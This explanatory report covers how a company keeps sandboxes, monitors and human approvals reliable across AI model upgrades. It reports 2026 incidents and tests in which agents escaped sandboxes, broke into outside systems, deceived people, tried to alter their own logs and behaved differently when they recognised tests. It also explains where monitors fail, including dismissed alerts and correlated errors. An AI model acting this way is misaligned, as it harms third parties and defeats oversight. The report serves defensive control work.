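Anthropic built simulations of its own incidents and ran older and newer models in them. One was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Another covered ordinary software tasks, such as data engineering, that the agent couldn't finish without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

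| Model | Did severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe harm here includes deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into someone else's system, all simulated. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much less of it than Mythos 5, but no less than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so the improvement in the hacking exercise is mostly a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad results. The fall in the last column is more convincing evidence of improvement, and it concerns work much closer to what the invoicing company's agent does.

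Measured rates of harmful behavior depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of Anthropic's hacking runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 runs at AISI. Anthropic's test counted more kinds of harm and used an AI model to simulate the environment and try to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figures.

Still, Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5 and clearly less inclined to overstep in these tests. A single upgrade can therefore make a model more capable but less inclined to overstep, and the second change improves the reliability only of controls that depend on what the model is willing to do.

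Better behavior does not always reduce the total risk. Suppose the old model tries to get past the filter in 10% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so that 0.1% of runs end in an escape. The new model tries in only 2% of runs but succeeds in 20% of its attempts, so 0.4% of its runs end in an escape, four times the old model's rate. If a hidden instruction leads either model to try in half of its runs, the escape rate rises to 0.5% for the old model and 10% for the new one.

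For each control, a company should therefore record separately how often the new model tried to get past it without being asked and how often it succeeded when told to try. The company should run the second test even if the first finds few or no attempts.

### Models that recognize a test

Test results can be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. It may do things it wouldn't do to real people because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, so the test overstates the danger. Or it may hold back because it thinks someone is checking its behavior, so the test understates the danger.

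In the simulated tests, recognizing the test may have made some models look worse and others look better than they would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in a test of its behavior, while the newer Claude models did this far more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's re-runs, where every model that did severe harm had said, correctly, that its surroundings were in some way fake.

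Bad test results still matter when a model thought the test was a simulation, because models can think the same about real situations. Mythos 5 said that its surroundings were simulated when it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal, non-test traffic. If a model behaves well only when it believes a situation is real, the company is relying on it to recognize real situations.

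More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, and later models may be better at telling the difference. Agents can infer a lot from small clues. In another AISI experiment, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name, even though staff had tried to hide it. The invoicing company has an advantage because it can build tests from its own old bug reports and real code. When it tests a filter or a sandbox, it also doesn't need to fool the agent, because it can tell the agent to attack.

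Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought of the right situation. Anthropic audits every model before release, but its audits gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic did have one faint signal. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits scored slightly worse on behavior tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, and it has added the missing situations to its tests.

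Something similar had happened with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed its behavior for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying conduct appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main control, and that more effort should go into gradual rollout and live monitoring. For the invoicing company, that could mean giving the new model a tenth of the bug reports at first, with the old model's permissions and a developer reading every transcript.

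## Noticing that a control has stopped working

A test shows that a control works on the day of the test. After that, a company's main evidence is the control's own log, and a monitor that misses every harmful action produces the same log as a monitor with no harmful actions to find.

Suppose the invoicing company's old agent took 10 harmful actions a year and the monitor caught 8 of them. In the year after an upgrade, the monitor raises only 2 correct alerts. The new agent may be taking 2 or 3 harmful actions a year, with the monitor still catching about 80% of them, or it may still be taking 10, with the monitor catching 20%. The log fits both explanations, and a manager who has just paid for a better model will probably believe the first.

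Other controls fail just as quietly. An open network connection causes no error message, and an approval looks the same in the record whether or not anyone read the request. Companies do hear complaints when controls block too much, which puts pressure on them to loosen controls. Often there is no pressure to tighten them until there is an incident.

### How long the 2026 failures went unseen

The dates below come from the organizations' own reports, except those for the false police tip, which come from Novaknown.

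| Failure | Time unseen | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 9 days, from July 11 to July 20 | Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI made the link four days later, while investigating an alert about its own systems |
| Agents at UK AISI acted against real people | 3 days, from July 25 to July 28 | AISI's security team, through general network monitoring |
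| Claude broke into three organizations' systems | Up to about 3 months, from April to late July | Anthropic, when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems | About 7 months, from January to August | Anthropic, while it gathered records for METR |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 72 days, from July 18 to September 28 | Anthropic, in its test logs |

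The nine days in the first row count only from the break-in, but agents had reached the internet through the package service by May 26, eight weeks before OpenAI made the link. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw cases of prohibited internet access.

The delay was shortest in the two cases where a security alarm went off. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert. But an agent doing harm through ordinary-looking traffic might not have set off that alarm.

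Sometimes a control run by an outside organization worked, but the AI company didn't hear about it. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed the malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it. Anthropic learned of the package only in its July review.

A search of old records can also miss incidents without anyone noticing. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding them again is a useful but limited check. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these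 four looked like.

### Alerts that people dismissed

On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research environment. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after a second alert, responders found that the package service had an unauthorized administrator-level user. They took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see why it mattered that agents were exchanging messages.

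Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. The alert may also have seemed less alarming because network scanning is a normal part of a hacking exercise.

Reviewers get into the habit of dismissing alerts because dismissing them is usually the right decision. If a monitor raises 8 correct alerts and 65 false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread is right 89% of the time. Anthropic found this problem in its training work, where automated monitors flag flawed tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

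OpenAI's new default is to stop an evaluation unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alarm.

The invoicing company could require anyone who dismisses an alert to write down which claim about the controls the alert concerns and why that claim is still true. At OpenAI on June 27, the claim would have been that agents could use the package service only to fetch packages, and the responders already had evidence that this was false.

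### Planted cases with known answers

A company can test whether a monitor that raises few alerts is working by planting harmful actions in the material the monitor reads and measuring what share it catches. Dividing the number of correct alerts about the agent's own actions by this catch rate gives an estimate of how many harmful actions the agent is taking. In the example of the 2 alerts, planted cases would show whether the catch rate was still 80% or had fallen to 20%.

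A small set of planted cases can't prove much about the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor catches all 20 cases in a set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all 60 cases in a larger set, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

The test set needs harmless cases too, because a monitor that blocks everything would get a perfect score on harmful cases alone. A log with no alerts doesn't show that a monitor works either, since a monitor that approves everything would produce the same log. In Xu's tests of monitors, several leading models gave much the same verdict however strong the evidence of a leak became.

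Past incidents are a good source of test cases, but the new model should also write some, because its misconduct may look different from the old model's. The company should keep some cases from whoever adjusts the monitor, as Apollo Research did when it attacked auto mode. Among the attacks Apollo held back, Anthropic's improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company should therefore rerun its old cases after every repair.

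A planted case should pass through the whole chain, from the monitor to the person on call. The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that a red-teaming exercise had covered only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A test of one component wouldn't reveal a failure like the one on June 27, when the security tool worked but the staff let the run continue.

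The company can test approvals in a similar way, by occasionally showing a developer a dangerous command that can't run. If it tells developers that this will happen but not when, they may also read ordinary prompts more carefully.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task needs to touch. The invoicing company could leave a fake database password in the sandbox and set off an alarm if anything tries to use it. False alarms should be rare, but the absence of an alarm shows only that nothing touched that particular decoy.

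### What to check between planted tests

A company should track, for each model version, what share of requests people approve, how long they take to decide, what share of alerts they dismiss, and what share of runs the monitor reads. If the approval rate jumps after an upgrade, the agent's proposals may have improved or people may have stopped paying attention. Planted prompts can help tell these apart.

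The share of runs that a monitor reads is easy to overlook. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. If a company reviews a random 5% of its transcripts, it has about a 30% chance of including at least one of seven bad runs. Monitoring also requires transcripts that the agent can't alter. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own actions, though none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

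A steady rate of blocked actions can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. The block rate shows that the classifier is running, but not how much it misses.

The company should also keep trying to break each limit it relies on. OpenAI warns that a security guarantee can lapse through human error or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it recommends that red-team agents test each guarantee continuously. The invoicing company could start by running a script inside the sandbox every night. The script would try to connect to an outside address, open the customer database and merge a change, and would page someone if any attempt succeeded. It should also try one connection that is supposed to work, so that the company can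 tell a secure sandbox from a broken script.

Within a day, such a script could find an open connection like the ones in Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't replace the search for less obvious flaws.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. A written list of conditions that trigger a review means nobody has to remember to reconsider.

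| Change | What may no longer be true | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A new model for the agent | Anything that relied on the old model's skill or behavior | Every test, though for a fixed limit it is enough to check that the access is still absent |
| Longer runs or a larger computing budget | The agent stops before it looks for a way around an obstacle | Escape tests at the new length, and planted cases late in long transcripts |
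| A new tool or service | The list of what the agent can reach | The substitution test, and the nightly script with the new route added |
| Wider permission | Any fixed limit that relied on the missing access | The substitution test for each claim that mentions that access |
| A new reviewer model or new instructions for it | The reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate | All planted cases, old and new |

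A supplier can update a model or a reviewer without announcing it or changing the product's name. The company should log the exact version wherever the supplier provides it, and run a small set of planted cases every week in case the supplier doesn't.

### Why multiplying miss rates overstates safety

Companies that use several controls often expect one to catch what another misses. The experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command makes it possible to check this, because the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's counts give the following table:

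| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If these misses were independent, about 100 commands (9.5%) would get past both. The actual number was 110 (10.4%).

The difference is clearer among the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers blocked 13.6% of all commands, so they would have caught about 16 of these if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. They caught 6, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognize as dangerous, which would explain the shortfall.

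If two controls have miss rates a and b, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the experiment, ρ was only about 0.09, and it made little difference because the testers missed most commands anyway. It matters much more when both controls are good. For two controls that each miss 10%:

| Correlation between misses | Share that gets past both |
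|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even the weak correlation from the experiment nearly doubles the share that gets through. With more layers, the error from assuming independence can become much larger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

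Dung and Mai examined seven ways of making AI systems themselves safe and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. One weakness they considered is that a technique may work only up to a certain level of capability. Controls around an agent can share this weakness too, so a single model upgrade could defeat several at once.

### Errors that AI models share

A company that uses one AI model to check another has reason to expect the two to miss some of the same problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain, and found that this excess agreement rises as models become more capable. The measure is (c − e) / (1 − e), where c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 for independent models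 and rises as they make more of the same mistakes.

In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a Llama model that had scored ten percentage points higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A monitor from the same model family as the agent may likewise accept mistakes it would make itself.

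Buying the monitor and the agent from different companies probably helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading the monitor along with the agent keeps the monitor from falling behind, but it may also make the two more likely to make the same mistakes.

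Later studies of forecasting found even stronger correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For copies of the same model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68. With an average correlation of ρ, n copies are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. If monitors behave similarly, asking ten copies to vote would be little better than asking one.

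These correlations may be higher than those between monitors, because forecasters tend to be wrong together whenever something unlikely happens. None of these studies tested monitors on an agent's conduct. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than the independence formula predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This matters when judging whether the models are too alike, but it doesn't help a company that relies on two monitors, because a harmful action does the same damage whatever the reason both missed it.

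The company should therefore run both monitors on the same planted cases and count how many both miss. If the number is high, a different kind of control will probably help more than a third monitor.

### Taking the invoicing company through an upgrade

Suppose the invoicing company puts a stronger model into its coding agent and keeps the same tools, files and network rules. The company goes through its list of claims and decides what each one needs.

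| Claim | What the new model changes | What to do until the test is done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't leak the database password, because the password isn't within its reach | Nothing. The claim stands if nobody has added the password | Search the agent's environment for stray credentials |
| The agent can't merge its own changes, because its token doesn't allow it | The new model may find a flaw in the server's checks, so the claim needs a test | Limit the token to one repository and one hour |
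| The agent can't send source code out through the network filter | The new model may find a flaw that the old one couldn't, so the claim needs a new escape test | Copy approved packages in and close the connection |
| The monitor catches misconduct | Its miss rate and alarm threshold may both be wrong, so it needs new planted cases | Have a developer read every transcript |
| A developer catches harmful changes | Faults may be harder to see, so the developers need planted faults written by the new model | Accept only small changes, and none to the tax code |
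| The agent ignores orders hidden in bug reports | It may be better or worse at this, so it needs a new prompt-injection test | Pass on only the invoice number and the totals |
| The agent reports when it can't finish | It may try harder to get around obstacles, so it needs reports that it can't resolve | Set a short time limit |

The company starts by giving the new model 30 of its next 300 bug reports. Even if all 30 go well, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, so the company also needs planted cases. It has the new model write 40 faulty changes and mixes them with ordinary ones. The monitor misses 10 and the developers miss 12. Multiplying the miss rates gives an expected 3 faulty changes missed by both, but the company counts 7. At that rate, 17.5% of such faults would reach customers, more than twice the expected 7.5%.

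A stronger monitor might catch some of the 10 missed faults but still miss most of those 7. The company finds that most of the 7 change the totals on a few unusual invoices, so it writes ordinary code that recalculates several thousand old invoices before and after each change and blocks any change that alters a total it wasn't meant to alter. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the change looks. But the company designed it around those 7 faults, so it needs a new set of faults to find out how well the check works.

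The company can then relax each temporary measure once the matching test has gone well. For example, if the new model escapes during the sandbox test, the network connection stays closed even if the monitor and the developers did well in their tests. The company increases the new model's share of the bug reports in steps, reruns the planted cases at each step, and keeps the old model ready to take over if the catch rate falls.
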